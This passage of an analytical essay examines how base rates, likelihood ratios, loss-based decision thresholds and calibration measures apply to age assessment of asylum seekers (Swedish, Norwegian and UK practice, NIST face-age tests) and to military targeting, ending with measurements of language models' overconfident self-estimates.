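Rättsmedicinalverket, the Swedish forensic board, promised in *Återrapportering medicinska åldersbedömningar* (2016) never to express more certainty than its methods allowed, so its reports used graded phrases. Its specimen report *Rättsmedicinskt utlåtande om ålder* (2017) has four grades for adulthood: the findings "show", "strongly indicate", "indicate" or "possibly indicate" that the person is 18 or older. The board noted that its methods could not support the top two. "Indicate" meant that, at the population level, the person was considerably more likely to be over 18 than under. The phrase came with a figure of about 10%, the share of children close to 18 whom the test might misjudge. A later specimen, also titled *Rättsmedicinskt utlåtande om ålder* (2020), gives the same phrase and figure for a male with a mature tooth and a mature knee.

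A caseworker could easily mistake the 10% for the chance that this applicant is a child. The same confusion surrounds Wolf's "false positives". Calculating the chance that a mature-looking person is a child from the share of children who look mature requires a base rate.

By 2022 the board had changed its margin of error for an "adult" finding to the share of people with that finding who are under 18, in a reference population spread evenly over the ages 15 to 21 (National Board of Forensic Medicine, 2022). For males the margin is about 2% when knee and tooth are both mature, 12% when only the knee is, and 35% when only the tooth is. The board's wording now varies with the margin, from "strongly indicates" to "possibly indicates". This is an improvement on a single 10% margin for everyone.

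Across all males with at least one mature body part, the margin is 11%. The board estimates that such a finding occurs in 78% of the adults and 10% of the children in its reference population, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7.8. Half of that population are children, so the posterior odds are also 7.8 to 1, and 1/8.8 is 11%. With a different share of children the same finding has a different margin:

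| Children among those tested | Children among "adult" results, at Mostad and Tamsen's error rates | Children among "adult" results, at the board's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 15% | 6% | 2% |
| 30% | 13% | 5% |
| 50% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 76% | 54% |

The National Board of Forensic Medicine concedes that the true age distribution would, in theory, reproduce the number of mistakes more accurately. It does not estimate that distribution from past applicants because the mix of applicants may change, and because using past applicants would make one person's result depend on who had taken the test before, which the board considers unreasonable. It also reran its model with two other age distributions and found that none of its phrases would change.

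The first reason supports updating the base rate, or reporting results for several. The second also applies to the board's own choice, which makes a person's result depend on an imaginary population. The reruns are a mild test because neither uses a population close to 15% children. One keeps children at half the population, and the other only reduces the number of younger children. If the 15% is right, the board's assumption favours the applicant, since it raises a 2% chance of being a child to 11%.

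The two sides disagree more seriously about the evidence itself, with likelihood ratios of 7.8 and 2.8. Part of the gap comes from the ages of the children. The board's reference population has as many 15-year-olds as 17-year-olds, whereas about 60% of the children in Mostad and Tamsen's starting age profile are 17. Boys of 15 rarely have mature knees, so including many of them makes the test look better. The rest of the gap comes from how the knee images are read. Mostad and Tamsen estimate that by 18.1 years half of males have a knee that the Swedish radiologists would call mature, while the board's figure is 18.7. They also report that German specialists re-examined 137 knees that the Swedes had judged mature and found 75 immature, though the cases were not chosen at random.

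Researchers at the board have since tested a newer model on people of known age. In a sample of 217 males, Heldring, Rezaie and colleagues (2024), in *A probability model for estimating age in young individuals*, found that using the knee alone misclassified only 4% of the boys as adults. This is much better than 33%, but the sample included boys of 14, who are easy to classify. Because "child" covers a range of ages, even a likelihood ratio for adult against child depends on which children and which adults are compared.

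### BioAlder's hidden assumption

Norway's immigration authorities faced a different form of the base-rate problem. Oslo University Hospital developed BioAlder, a tool that estimates a person's age from the developmental stage of a wisdom tooth or hand. It gives two age intervals, meant to contain the true age with 75% and 95% probability. If the lower end of the 75% interval falls exactly at 18, 12.5% of the probability lies below 18 and 87.5% above. The immigration directorate read this as an 87.5% probability that the applicant was an adult.

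Aarseth, Sund and colleagues called this reading a statistical fallacy in *Erroneous age assessment of young asylum seekers* (2022), because the intervals are based on the assumption that the people tested are spread evenly across the ages. They imagine 100 applicants who say they are 17, ten of whom are 18. A test that correctly flags 90% of the 18-year-olds and wrongly flags 6% of the 17-year-olds would flag nine adults and five children, so the probability that a flagged person is an adult is 9/14, or 64%.

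Their error rates are for illustration and make the test look more accurate than it is, since no dental or skeletal test separates 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds so well. The share of adults is also a guess, and a different share would change the answer. If the 87.5% came from a population in which half were adults, the likelihood ratio was 7. With the same ratio, the probability of adulthood would fall to 44% among applicants of whom 10% were adults. It would rise to almost 98% if 85% were adults, as Mostad and Tamsen estimated for Sweden. The tool's output was therefore too confident for some groups and too cautious for others, and the directorate could not tell which error applied to the group it was assessing.

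Aarseth and colleagues also quote an appeal court that took BioAlder's safety margin to mean that nobody would be assessed as older than they were. A 75% interval cannot guarantee this even when its assumptions are correct, because one person in eight would be younger than its lower end.

### What a report can state

A verdict such as "adult" is easy to act on but hard to check. *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination*, a paper on software that reads hand X-rays, recommends stating a probability instead, such as a 90% probability that the person is over 18. A decision-maker needs this kind of posterior probability, but its base rate must fit the case. If the report also gives the base rate, the reader can replace it if it doesn't fit. *Diagnostic performance of Demirjian's third molar maturation stages G, G1, and H*, a study of wisdom teeth, reports that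 a fully mature tooth raises a male's probability of being 18 or over from a base rate of 41% to 80%. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives a likelihood ratio of 5.7. In a group where only 10% are adults, the same tooth would raise the probability to 39%.

An age interval conveys the imprecision of the method more vividly. *Minor or adult?*, a survey of Nordic practice by Richter, Kvaal and colleagues, states that Danish reports give a most likely age with margins of one, two and three standard deviations, where each standard deviation is taken as one year. But an official cannot tell from an interval of 17 to 21 how likely the person is to be under 18. Like BioAlder's intervals, it may also depend on an assumption about who takes the test.

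A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence without including the base rate. The Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee recommended that Britain consider this approach. Social workers would first interview the young person and settle on an age, without seeing any scans. Specialists would then divide the probability of the scan results at that age by their probability at the age the person claims. The committee treats a ratio above 100 as strong support for the social workers' age and one below 10 as weak support, with reciprocal limits for the claimed age.

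Its main example is an Iranian who says he is 17 years and 7 months old but whom social workers judge to be exactly four years older. If his wisdom teeth, wrist and collarbone are all still growing, the ratio is 1/375, which is strong evidence for his own account. If the teeth and wrist have matured but the collarbone has not, the ratio is 56, which is moderate evidence for the social workers' figure.

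Comparing two exact ages avoids having to decide which children and which adults to count, but it answers a narrower question than the one officials face. A man who is very unlikely to be 17 may be 19 rather than 21, and evidence that separates 17 from 21 may barely separate 17 from 18. The committee suggests calculating the ratio for a range of possible ages, which would help.

But it wrongly says that the ratio expresses the "balance of probabilities" as a single number. That is true only if the two ages were equally probable before the scans. If a convincing school record had already made 17 a hundred times more probable than 21, a ratio of 56 in favour of 21 would still leave 17 more probable. Specialists also confuse likelihood ratios with probabilities. Richter and colleagues describe Swedish reports as giving probabilities in one passage and likelihood ratios in another.

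The same calculation works for the photograph of the girl on the coast. If the software's average error is two and a half years and its estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an estimate of 19 is only about 1.6 times as probable for a 19-year-old as for a 16-year-old. An officer who thought the two ages equally probable beforehand should now put the probability that she is 19 at 61%, which is far less decisive than the number on the screen looks.

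### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that a person is protected, L_exclusion the loss from treating a protected person as unprotected, and L_inclusion the loss from the opposite mistake. Treating the person as unprotected has an expected loss of p × L_exclusion, because it is a mistake only if they are protected. Treating them as protected has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_inclusion. The first is smaller when

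p < L_inclusion / (L_inclusion + L_exclusion)

and the right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. If wrongful exclusion is 19 times worse, it is 1/20, or 5%. A Swedish applicant with an "adult" result and a 6% probability of being a child would then keep a child's protection, although he is almost certainly an adult. That result is close, since with a factor of 15 the threshold would be just over 6% and the decision would change.

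The threshold also shows how strong the evidence has to be. With a factor of 19, the posterior odds of adulthood must exceed 19 to 1. The likelihood ratio must therefore exceed about 3.4 where 85% of those tested are adults, 19 where half are, and 171 where 10% are.

Applying the 5% threshold to each combination of findings works much better than applying it to the label. The following table uses Mostad and Tamsen's estimates for the 7,810 males with an "adult" result. Each wrongful inclusion counts as one unit of loss and each wrongful exclusion as 19.

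| Rule | Children treated as adults | Adults treated as children | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all of them as adults | 530 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Treat all of them as children | 0 | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| Treat as adults only those in groups with under 5% children | 45 | 3,000 | 3,800 |

The third rule treats people as adults if their teeth and knee are both mature, or if their teeth are mature and the knee scan is missing. It roughly halves the loss without any new test, because it uses findings that the label leaves out.

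A cut-off implies how bad one mistake is relative to the other. In their validation, Heldring and colleagues classed people as adults when the probability of being under 18 was below 35%, which they describe as a way to reduce the number of children classed as adults. It does so compared with a 50% cut-off, but it makes sense only if classing a child as an adult is about 1.9 times as bad as classing an adult as a child. Vestner's example of a targeting threshold in war, 80% certainty, implies that attacking a civilian is four times as bad as sparing a fighter. A commander or minister who finds either ratio unacceptable should want a different cut-off.

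### When more evidence is worth the delay

An official can often postpone the decision and look for more evidence. This is worthwhile when the evidence is expected to reduce loss by more than the search and delay would add. Evidence that could not change the decision has no value for this purpose. If a person has a 60% probability of being a child and the threshold for protection is 5%, a further "adult" result with a likelihood ratio of 2 would lower the probability only to 43%, and the person would still be protected.

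When the probability is near the decision threshold, a good second test can greatly reduce the expected loss. Suppose 100 people have an "adult" result but six of them are children, and a second test returns "adult" for 90% of adults and 10% of children. Without the second test, the better policy is to treat everyone as a child, which gives a loss of 94 units, one for each adult wrongly included. With it, officials on average wrongly treat about nine adults as children and 0.6 of a child as an adult, for a loss of about 21 units. The second test therefore saves about 73 units, and is worth using if its expense and harm, including any harm from waiting, total less than 0.73 units per person.

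This works only if the second test adds something new. The Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee treats the wrist and the knee as one source of evidence, because both mature with puberty, and would combine either one with the teeth and the collarbone. The choice of test also depends on the person. Half of girls have a mature knee by about 17, so a mature knee would reveal little about whether the girl on the coast is 16 or 19. The Swedish board draws no conclusion about a girl whose knee is mature and whose tooth is not.

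The committee also describes a sequence in which doctors take images only if doubt remains after the interviews. People whose cases are already clear avoid imaging, but a long assessment has drawbacks. Teeth and bones keep maturing while officials wait, and if the applicant is an adult, the children who live with them are at risk in the meantime.

Nobody can undo an attack, but a commander who spares a man today may still be able to attack him tomorrow. Suppose Christo's analyst puts the probability that the man is a civilian at 5%, and regards killing a civilian as nine times as bad as letting a fighter go. The threshold is 10%, so the formula favours an attack, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. Now suppose another hour of surveillance would settle the man's status, but he may get away in that time. If he is a fighter, which is 95% likely, the loss from his escape is one unit. Waiting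 is therefore better as long as the chance of escape is below 0.45/0.95, or 47%. Real surveillance seldom settles anything completely, and a fighter may do harm within the hour, both of which lower that figure. Still, it may be better to keep looking even when the formula favours an attack.

### Who should set the base rate and the losses

The base rate is a matter of fact, but it depends on the choice of group. *Predicting chronological age of 14 or 18 in adolescents*, a study of dental age estimation, took its base rate from national population statistics, in which about 40% of people aged 12 to 20 are 18 or over. That rate suits someone chosen at random from the age range. But people are sent for an age test because someone doubted their stated age, and the share of adults among them changes whenever officials become more or less suspicious. If the officials who doubt applicants also set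 the base rate, they can count their suspicion twice, once in the prior odds and again as evidence from the interview.

An independent statistical body would be a better choice. It could estimate the base rate from cases where reliable documents turned up later, correct for how those cases are unusual, and publish a range. Reports could then give the likelihood ratio and the resulting probability at several base rates, as in the table above. This would also partly address the Swedish board's worry about judging one person by those who came before, because the applicant's lawyer could see how much of the result came from the group's base rate and argue that the client belongs to a different group.

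Setting the losses is a moral and political matter, on which a dentist or a software company has no special authority. Parliaments and ministers can set them for age decisions, within the law, and answer for them publicly. In war, states would have to set them in advance for each type of operation, because an analyst with three minutes to decide cannot. Whoever sets the losses should reconsider them when the consequences change. If a child classed as an adult can get a new decision within two days rather than a year, wrongful exclusion does less harm and the threshold can be somewhat higher.

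People who set one of these numbers often set the other without saying so. The National Board of Forensic Medicine explains that it did not want to set the upper age of its reference population too high, because adding older people would lower the calculated probability of childhood and lead to more children being misjudged. The concern for children is admirable, but it is a judgement about losses, and here it enters the calculation through the base rate. A minister who then chose a cautious threshold would unknowingly apply the same caution twice.

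An official who sees only the label "adult" cannot tell whether the evidence was strong, whether most people tested were adults anyway, or whether the designer gave little weight to the harm of misclassifying a child. If a court later ruled that this harm deserved more weight, nobody could tell from the labels alone which old decisions should change.

### Can such losses be compared?

Many people will object that no number can express how much worse it is to detain a 16-year-old among adults than to place a 19-year-old in a school. The two harms differ in kind and fall on different people. Heldring and colleagues point to further harms from treating adults as children, such as the loss of resources meant for minors and the chance that an adult escapes prosecution. It is not obvious how to weigh these against a child's safety either.

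Any rule that sometimes treats people as unprotected risks wrongly excluding some of them in return for something else, so choosing such a rule implies a comparison of the harms even when nobody makes one explicitly. Nobody may believe in the ratio of harms that a cut-off implies, which is a reason to calculate it and see whether anyone will defend it.

A more radical version of the objection holds that a child's right to protection should not be weighed against anything else. If this means that no risk of violating the right is acceptable, the threshold is zero. Officials could then never treat an undocumented person as an adult on evidence of this sort, because no test brings the probability of childhood to zero. Most people who take rights seriously accept some risk, but they can still insist on things the formula leaves out, such as a minimum quality of evidence, a hearing for the applicant,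 or a limit on how heavily inconvenience to the state may count as a loss.

The formula also works without an exact ratio. If the people responsible agree only that wrongful exclusion is between 10 and 50 times as bad as wrongful inclusion, the threshold lies between about 2% and 9%. Among the Swedish males with an "adult" result, those with a 1% probability of being a child fall below this range, and those with a 19% or 24% probability fall above it. The disagreement affects only the cases in between, such as males with a mature knee and no usable image of the teeth, who have a 5% probability of being a child. Another test is most likely to be worth the wait in these cases.

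## Whether stated confidence matches reality

If an official treats people as adults when a system gives them a 5% chance of being children, that 5% needs to be accurate. If 15 of every 100 such people are children, the official wrongly treats three times as many children as adults as the rule allows for. Checking whether a system is calibrated requires cases where the truth is known. Age researchers can use people with birth certificates, but armies rarely have anything comparable.

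### Measuring calibration

Suppose software gives a probability of adulthood to 1,000 people whose ages are on record. To keep the arithmetic short, it states only three different values:

| Stated probability of being an adult | People | Adults among them | Actual share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% |

A reliability diagram plots the actual share of adults against the stated probability of adulthood. The points of a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Here they all lie below it, so the software's stated probabilities are too high at every level. Real software produces many different probabilities, so testers sort them into bins, such as 90% to 100%.

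Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average absolute gap between the stated and actual share in each bin, weighted by the number of people in the bin. The gaps in the example are 5, 10 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 points.

That number doesn't show the direction of the errors or where they occur. Suppose a minister lets officials treat people as adults if the chance that they are children is at most 7%. Officials will then treat everyone in the bottom row as an adult, because the software puts the chance at 5%, even though 10% of the people in that row are children. A 5-point error would hardly matter for a person rated 60%, whom the rule protects anyway. The measure also depends on the choice of bins, since overestimates and underestimates inside a wide bin can cancel out.

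The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that someone is an adult and the outcome, counted as 1 for an adult and 0 for a child. A stated 95% contributes 0.0025 if the person is an adult and 0.9025 if the person is a child, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The software in the example gets 0.162. The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

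### The same number for everyone

Of the 1,000 people in the example, 770 are adults. A program that ignored the photographs and gave everyone a 77% chance of being an adult would have an expected calibration error of zero. It would also be useless, because it would give the same answer for a 14-year-old girl and a 40-year-old man. A buyer who compared products on calibration error alone would choose it over the software in the table.

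The constant 77% has a Brier score of 0.177, slightly worse than the software's 0.162, because the software does separate adults from children to some extent. The AUROC is a common measure of separation that ignores calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adult receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen child, and it equals 0.5 for a constant rating and 1 for a perfect ranking. A buyer therefore needs either separate measures of calibration and separation or a score, such as Brier's, that reflects both.

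Recalibrating the software in this example to state 55%, 70% and 90% instead of 60%, 80% and 95% would reduce its calibration error to zero but improve its Brier score only from 0.162 to 0.158. Most of the remaining loss comes from photographs that contain too little information to tell an adult from a child.

### Repairing calibration

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It converts each probability into odds, takes the logarithm, divides by a constant T (the "temperature"), and converts the result back. A T above 1 makes every answer less confident without changing anyone's place in the ranking. Developers choose T by testing different values on cases they did not use for training. In the example, a T of 1.4 turns 60%, 80% and 95% into 57%, 73% and 89%, which is close to the actual shares.

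With two categories, temperature scaling can only pull probabilities towards 50% or push them away from it. Suppose the software also gave some people a 30% probability of being adults when only 20% of them were. A T of 1.4 would raise the 30% to 35% and make the error worse. A system that overstates the probability of adulthood at every level needs all its probabilities lowered, which more flexible methods can do. One replaces each score with the share of people at that score whom testers found to be adults.

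The reliability of any of these corrections depends on the cases used to make it. If a port's mix of adults and children differs from the test set's but the photographs are similar, officials can keep the likelihood ratios and update the base rate. If the port's photographs are darker or blurrier, the likelihood ratios change, and the developer needs local photographs of people whose ages are known. Ages are hard to confirm for people who arrive without papers, and those whose documents turn up later may not be typical.

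### When the total is right and a group is wrong

A system might give each of 1,000 people a 90% probability of being an adult. Suppose 800 of them come from a group in which 95% of the people with this rating are adults, and 200 from a group in which 70% are. The total is 760 + 140 = 900 adults, which matches the stated 90%. But the larger group contains 40 children and the smaller group 60, so treating everyone with this rating as an adult would be wrong for 5% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one.

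Suppose officials regard wrongful exclusion as seven times as bad as wrongful inclusion, which puts the decision threshold at 12.5%. Every person has a stated 10% chance of being a child, so officials treat all 1,000 as adults and wrongly exclude 100 children. If the system instead gave 30% for the 200 people in the smaller group and 5% for the other 800, officials would protect all 200. They would wrongly exclude 40 children and wrongly include 140 adults. Counting each wrongful inclusion as one unit of loss, the total would fall from 700 to 420.

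Calibration within groups requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies in each group separately. Probabilities that are calibrated for girls, boys, Africans and Europeans can still be wrong for African girls, because errors can cancel out inside each broader group. Multicalibration is a stricter requirement. The developer names a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and the probabilities must be approximately right at every level in all of them. An algorithm can achieve this by repeatedly finding a group and a probability level where the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency exceeds some tolerance, then moving those predictions towards the observed frequency. Each correction reduces the average squared error, so the process has to end.

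Observed shares are unreliable in small groups. With 200 people and an observed share of 70%, the true rate is probably between 64% and 76%. With 20 people, it could be from about 50% to 90%, and an algorithm that "corrected" the predictions to 70% might be fitting noise. The number of groups also grows quickly. Two sexes, six regions of birth and four ages (14 to 17) make 48 groups. With ten probability levels and 100 people in each cell, a test would need 48,000 people of known age. Merging groups makes the estimates more reliable but can hide the differences that the test should find.

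Correcting for region raises a legal and moral question, because two people with identical facial age estimates would receive different probabilities of being a child. Officials would often have to rely on a claimed birthplace, which some people would have reason to misstate. But without a correction, the extra errors fall on the children of one group. Better photographs and training data would avoid this dilemma. Until they exist, using a cautious threshold for everyone seems better than falsely claiming that the same conversion from estimate to probability works for every group.

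### Why an average error in years is not a probability

The Home Office's figure of about two and a half years for the best systems at ages 16 to 18 is a mean absolute error. This is the average gap between estimated and true age across the test photographs, regardless of whether each estimate is too high or too low. A system that always adds two and a half years therefore has the same mean absolute error as one that always subtracts them, but the first classes every 17-year-old as an adult and the second classes none of them as adults.

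Developers can correct a constant error by subtracting it, but not errors that vary from one estimate to the next. Two systems with the same average error can also differ in how often they make very large mistakes, which do the most harm at a cautious threshold. POST reports that Yoti, a British supplier, gives its own average error as 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. POST also cites a 2026 government study, which warns that software with an average error of one to two years could still mistake a 16-year-old for an 18-year-old.

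To turn an estimate of 19 into a probability, an officer needs to know how often people of each age receive that estimate from similar photographs, and how common each age is among the people tested. The average error doesn't provide either. Without this information, the earlier calculation for the girl on the coast assumed a bell curve centred on the true age. Tests on border photographs suggest that this assumption overstated the software's accuracy.

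### NIST's tests

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports NIST's results on about 11 million photographs from American visa offices, police stations, immigration offices and border crossings. As of the August 2025 update, Cognitec's algorithm estimated the ages of people aged 18 to 24 with an average error of 2.5 years on immigration-office photographs and 3.1 years on border photographs. The average errors of all the algorithms on the border photographs ranged from 2.4 to 5.7 years.

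Hanaoka and colleagues consider the average error inappropriate for age checks because it does not count large overestimates. They report instead how many people of each age receive an estimate at or above a challenge age. For Cognitec's algorithm on the immigration-office photographs, which are of good quality, the results were:

| True age | Estimated at 25 or over | Estimated at 28 or over |
|---|---|---|
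| 14 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 18 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 19 | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 3.2% |

Of the 19-year-olds, 7.8% receive an estimate of 25 or over, compared with 1.6% of the 16-year-olds. Such an estimate is therefore 4.9 times as probable for a 19-year-old, which makes it fairly good evidence against a claim to be 16. With photographs like these, a challenge age of 25 would protect nearly all children, but it would leave most young adults, including 92% of 19-year-olds, for a fuller assessment. As with the Swedish knee scans, the method would look much safer if it were tested on many younger children than if it were tested mostly on 17-year-olds.

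The figures in the table are averages across 12 groups, one for each combination of two sexes and six regions of birth. Among 17-year-old girls from East Africa, 8% were estimated to be 25 or older, plus or minus 3 percentage points. The figure was 0.6% for both East African boys and East European girls, and zero for East European boys. NIST's East African countries include Ethiopia, Somalia and Sudan but not Eritrea, so even this breakdown may not describe an Eritrean girl well.

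The best algorithm misclassified 1.9% of 17-year-olds as 25 or over, and the worst misclassified 52%. No algorithm was best on every measure, and *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reports that rankings change with age weighting, demographics, image resolution and threshold. Cognitec (2025) advertised the best average rank across sexes and regions in NIST's test, but that rank compares its software with competitors' and does not show that the software is accurate enough to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

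Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes NIST results from May 2026 in which the newest algorithms had lower average errors and smaller demographic gaps. Cognitec's new version reached the top five at a challenge age of 25 and reduced its average error for East African women and girls.

### The same software with a threshold of 18

Lighthouse Reports analysed NIST's data on that new version in June 2026, using a threshold of 18. The software classed more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults on border photographs, and more than one third on the better immigration-office photographs. Jha attributes the two-thirds figure to a leaked Home Office evaluation, but it comes from NIST's data.

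More than half of the 16-year-olds photographed at the border therefore received an estimate of 18 or over. If the girl on the coast is telling the truth, an estimate of 19 would not be surprising. The mistake was more common for boys in the border photographs and for girls in the immigration-office photographs.

The two shares also limit how strongly an "over 18" result can support adulthood. Even if the software classed every adult correctly, the result would be less than 1.5 times as probable for an adult as for a 16-year-old on border photographs (1 divided by two thirds), and less than 3 times as probable on the better ones. An officer who initially thought the girl was equally likely to be 16 or an adult could raise the probability of adulthood to at most 60% after a border photograph. Someone who calibrated the system on the better photographs might state as much as 75%. That figure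 would be wrong at the border because the calibration doesn't hold for a worse camera, even if the software and the people's ages are the same.

Region of birth has a similar effect. Across NIST's datasets, the software classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, but fewer than a quarter of East European ones. If it correctly classes 95% of adults from both regions, an "over 18" result has a likelihood ratio below 1.9 for West Africans and above 3.8 for East Europeans. A system that converts this result to a probability in the same way for both groups will therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

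A higher challenge age reduces the number of children whom the software classes as adults, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widens the relative gap between groups. With a threshold of 18, a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an East European one to be misclassified. With a threshold of 24, the West African was more than ten times as likely. This is common when comparing the tails of two distributions. Suppose the estimates for 16-year-olds in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of three years, one centred on 16 and the other on 18. At a threshold of 18, the error rates are 25% and 50%. At 24, they are 0.4% and 2.3%, so the ratio rises from 2 to 6 while the difference shrinks from 25 percentage points to 2. Errors are much rarer in both groups at the higher threshold, but most of those that remain affect one group, which is a reason to report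 both the ratio and the difference.

### The leaked Home Office evaluation

Before it chose Cognitec, the Home Office ran its own tests of seven products on 2.5 million images, according to an internal report dated April 2025 that Lighthouse Reports obtained. Most of the images came from visas and residence permits, and a smaller number showed asylum seekers. The Home Office refused Lighthouse Reports' freedom of information request for the report, saying it needed a "safe space" for internal debate.

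The results mainly concern the "best performing supplier", which may or may not be Cognitec. Its software on average estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18, and it performed worse on female faces. The average error for male Sub-Saharan Africans was double that of other groups. For Sub-Saharan African girls under 18 it was 4.6 years, and an overestimate of that size could make a 14-year-old appear to be an adult. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group in British age assessments in 2025, so an overall error rate from a test with a smaller share of them would understate the errors at the border.

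Only about 500 people in the test had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when the Home Office plans to use the software. Those photographs were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. The test could not show whether poor estimates came from the image quality or from the effects of the journey on people's faces. Taking a good photograph and a bad one on the same day would help to separate these causes. A sample of 500 is enough to detect a large overall error, but if it were spread evenly over NIST's 12 groups, each group would have only about 40 people. At that size, an observed error rate of 10% has a margin of about 9 points either way.

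In its reply to Lighthouse Reports, the Home Office repeated that the software will not overrule officers, and said they will always treat people as children when there is uncertainty, until a further assessment. It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review its tests independently. *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers' Faces for Age Checks* (2026) reports that the ministry did not answer questions about how it would use the software in real conditions. Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood*, a campaign page from October 2026, accuses the ministry of refusing to publish its impact assessments.

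Cognitec replied that demographic differences affect every algorithm in NIST's test, that the causes are complex and often involve image quality, and that its own algorithm's bias is low compared with others of similar accuracy. These points may be true, and they may make Cognitec a sensible choice among suppliers, but they don't make its age estimates reliable for a West African teenager in a poor photograph.

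The best argument for the software is that people judge age less accurately without it. Loughborough University's *UK Home Office to use AI age estimation on asylum seekers* cites research with passport-style photographs in which people typically misjudged a stranger's age by about eight years. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* reports that British officials, working without software, wrongly identified 755 children as adults in 2025. But the photograph study is not directly comparable to an officer's decision, because the officer meets the person, hears them speak and must find them "significantly over 18" to treat them as an adult. Trials in shops don't settle the question either. Human Rights Watch's *UK Plans AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* points out that companies set those systems to check whether customers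 looked under 25, which left a wide margin for error.

The promise to treat uncertain cases as children is good, but it depends on calibration. An officer who sees an estimate of 19 has to know that, for this face and camera, the person's true age is still very uncertain. The Home Office could make the promise concrete by publishing the distribution of estimates for each true age from 14 to 25, using photographs from first encounters. NIST's online card for Cognitec gives full curves only for ages 16 and 25, so a reader can work out how often a 16-year-old receives an estimate of 19, but cannot compare that with the rate for actual 19-year-olds.

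### Why calibration is harder in war

No document can prove whether a man belonged to an armed group on a given day the way a passport can prove his age. The survivor of the 2019 raid in Syria and the US military disagree about who the dead men were, so testers have to decide whom to believe before they can count the software's output in that case as right or wrong.

Developers who don't know people's true status often use earlier human judgements as labels. Suppose analysts have labelled 1,000 men as fighters, but 300 of them are civilians. Software trained to predict these labels may be perfectly calibrated against them, so that analysts labelled as fighters 95% of the men it rates 95% likely to be fighters. If 30% of the fighter labels in that group are also wrong, only about two thirds of the group are fighters. The reliability diagram would still look excellent, because it measures agreement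 with the analysts.

Age-assessment software could give very different probabilities depending on whose decisions it learned from. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, reports that border officials classed people as adults in 51% of their initial decisions between July 2025 and March 2026, whereas local authorities found 28% of the people they assessed to be adults. The Home Office warns against comparing the rates directly because the two kinds of assessment differ.

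Armies also investigate some cases far more often than others. They may examine a strike after an allegation of civilian harm, but they have little reason to find out whether a man who scored 3 out of 10 was a fighter. Suppose a system gives 1,000 men a 90% probability of being fighters, and investigators establish the status of 100 of them and find that 90 were fighters. If they chose the 100 at random, the share among all 1,000 is probably between 84% and 96%. If they looked only at cases where evidence was easy to find, then based on the data alone the share could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, because the other 900 could all be civilians or all fighters.

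Opponents can also make a well-calibrated system obsolete. If fighters learn that changing phones often attracts attention, they may keep one phone or leave it at home with a relative, who then looks suspicious instead of them. Civilians change their habits too, for example when bombing forces them to move or destroys a phone network. A pattern that was rare among civilians in peacetime can become common, which lowers its likelihood ratio even if no fighter is trying to deceive the system.

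### What an army can still test

An army can measure how often a system wrongly flags people whose civilian status is not in dispute, such as teachers, nurses and aid workers who have agreed to take part. Suppose it flags 4% of them, and a city has a million civilians and at most 20,000 fighters. If the same rate holds for all civilians, the system will flag 40,000 of them, so at most a third of the people it flags are fighters, even if it flags every fighter. The army can calculate this limit without knowing which of the flagged people are fighters. But the rate may be higher for young warehouse workers, who may resemble fighters more than nurses do, so the volunteers should include people like them. The army would also have to protect the volunteers' data, which could endanger them if it leaked.

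Random audits would help with the unchecked cases. Each month, a separate team could investigate a random sample of people at every score level without seeing the scores or earlier labels. The team could then report two calibration figures, one counting every unresolved case as a civilian and the other counting every unresolved case as a fighter. A wide gap between the figures would mean that nobody knows whether the system is calibrated, and commanders should know this before relying on it.

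Parts of the system are easier to test. Exercises can show whether an image classifier recognises trucks under trees or in dust, because the army knows where the trucks are. Analysts can also ask for predictions about events they will soon observe, such as whether a vehicle will enter a known depot by nightfall, and calculate a Brier score. Neither test establishes whether a driver is a civilian, but both can expose overconfidence in the evidence used to make that judgement.

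To detect changes in behaviour, developers should test on later data than they trained on. A random split of one year's records puts the same behaviour in both halves, which makes the system look more stable than it is. Calibrating on January to June and testing on July to December is fairer. If calibration deteriorates within two months, a yearly review is far too slow. If testers cannot check calibration in this way, a number such as "90%" has not been shown to match a frequency, and the army should present it as a ranking score.

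### Confidence that language models state

A language model, software that generates text, is another source of stated confidence. An analyst who uses one to summarise intelligence reports can also ask how sure it is and will get a fluent answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this answer is just more generated text, because training teaches a model the way people talk about being sure, which is no guide to its own accuracy. It cites research that found models were systematically overconfident when asked in common ways. The paper argues for a different kind of model, so its explanation is partly advocacy, but recent measurements support the concern.

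Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to estimate its probability of resolving each of a set of open research problems in mathematics, then had it try 87 of them. Its average stated probability was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. The expected calibration error was 51 points and the Brier score 0.351. A constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09, although nobody could have known the 10% rate in advance.

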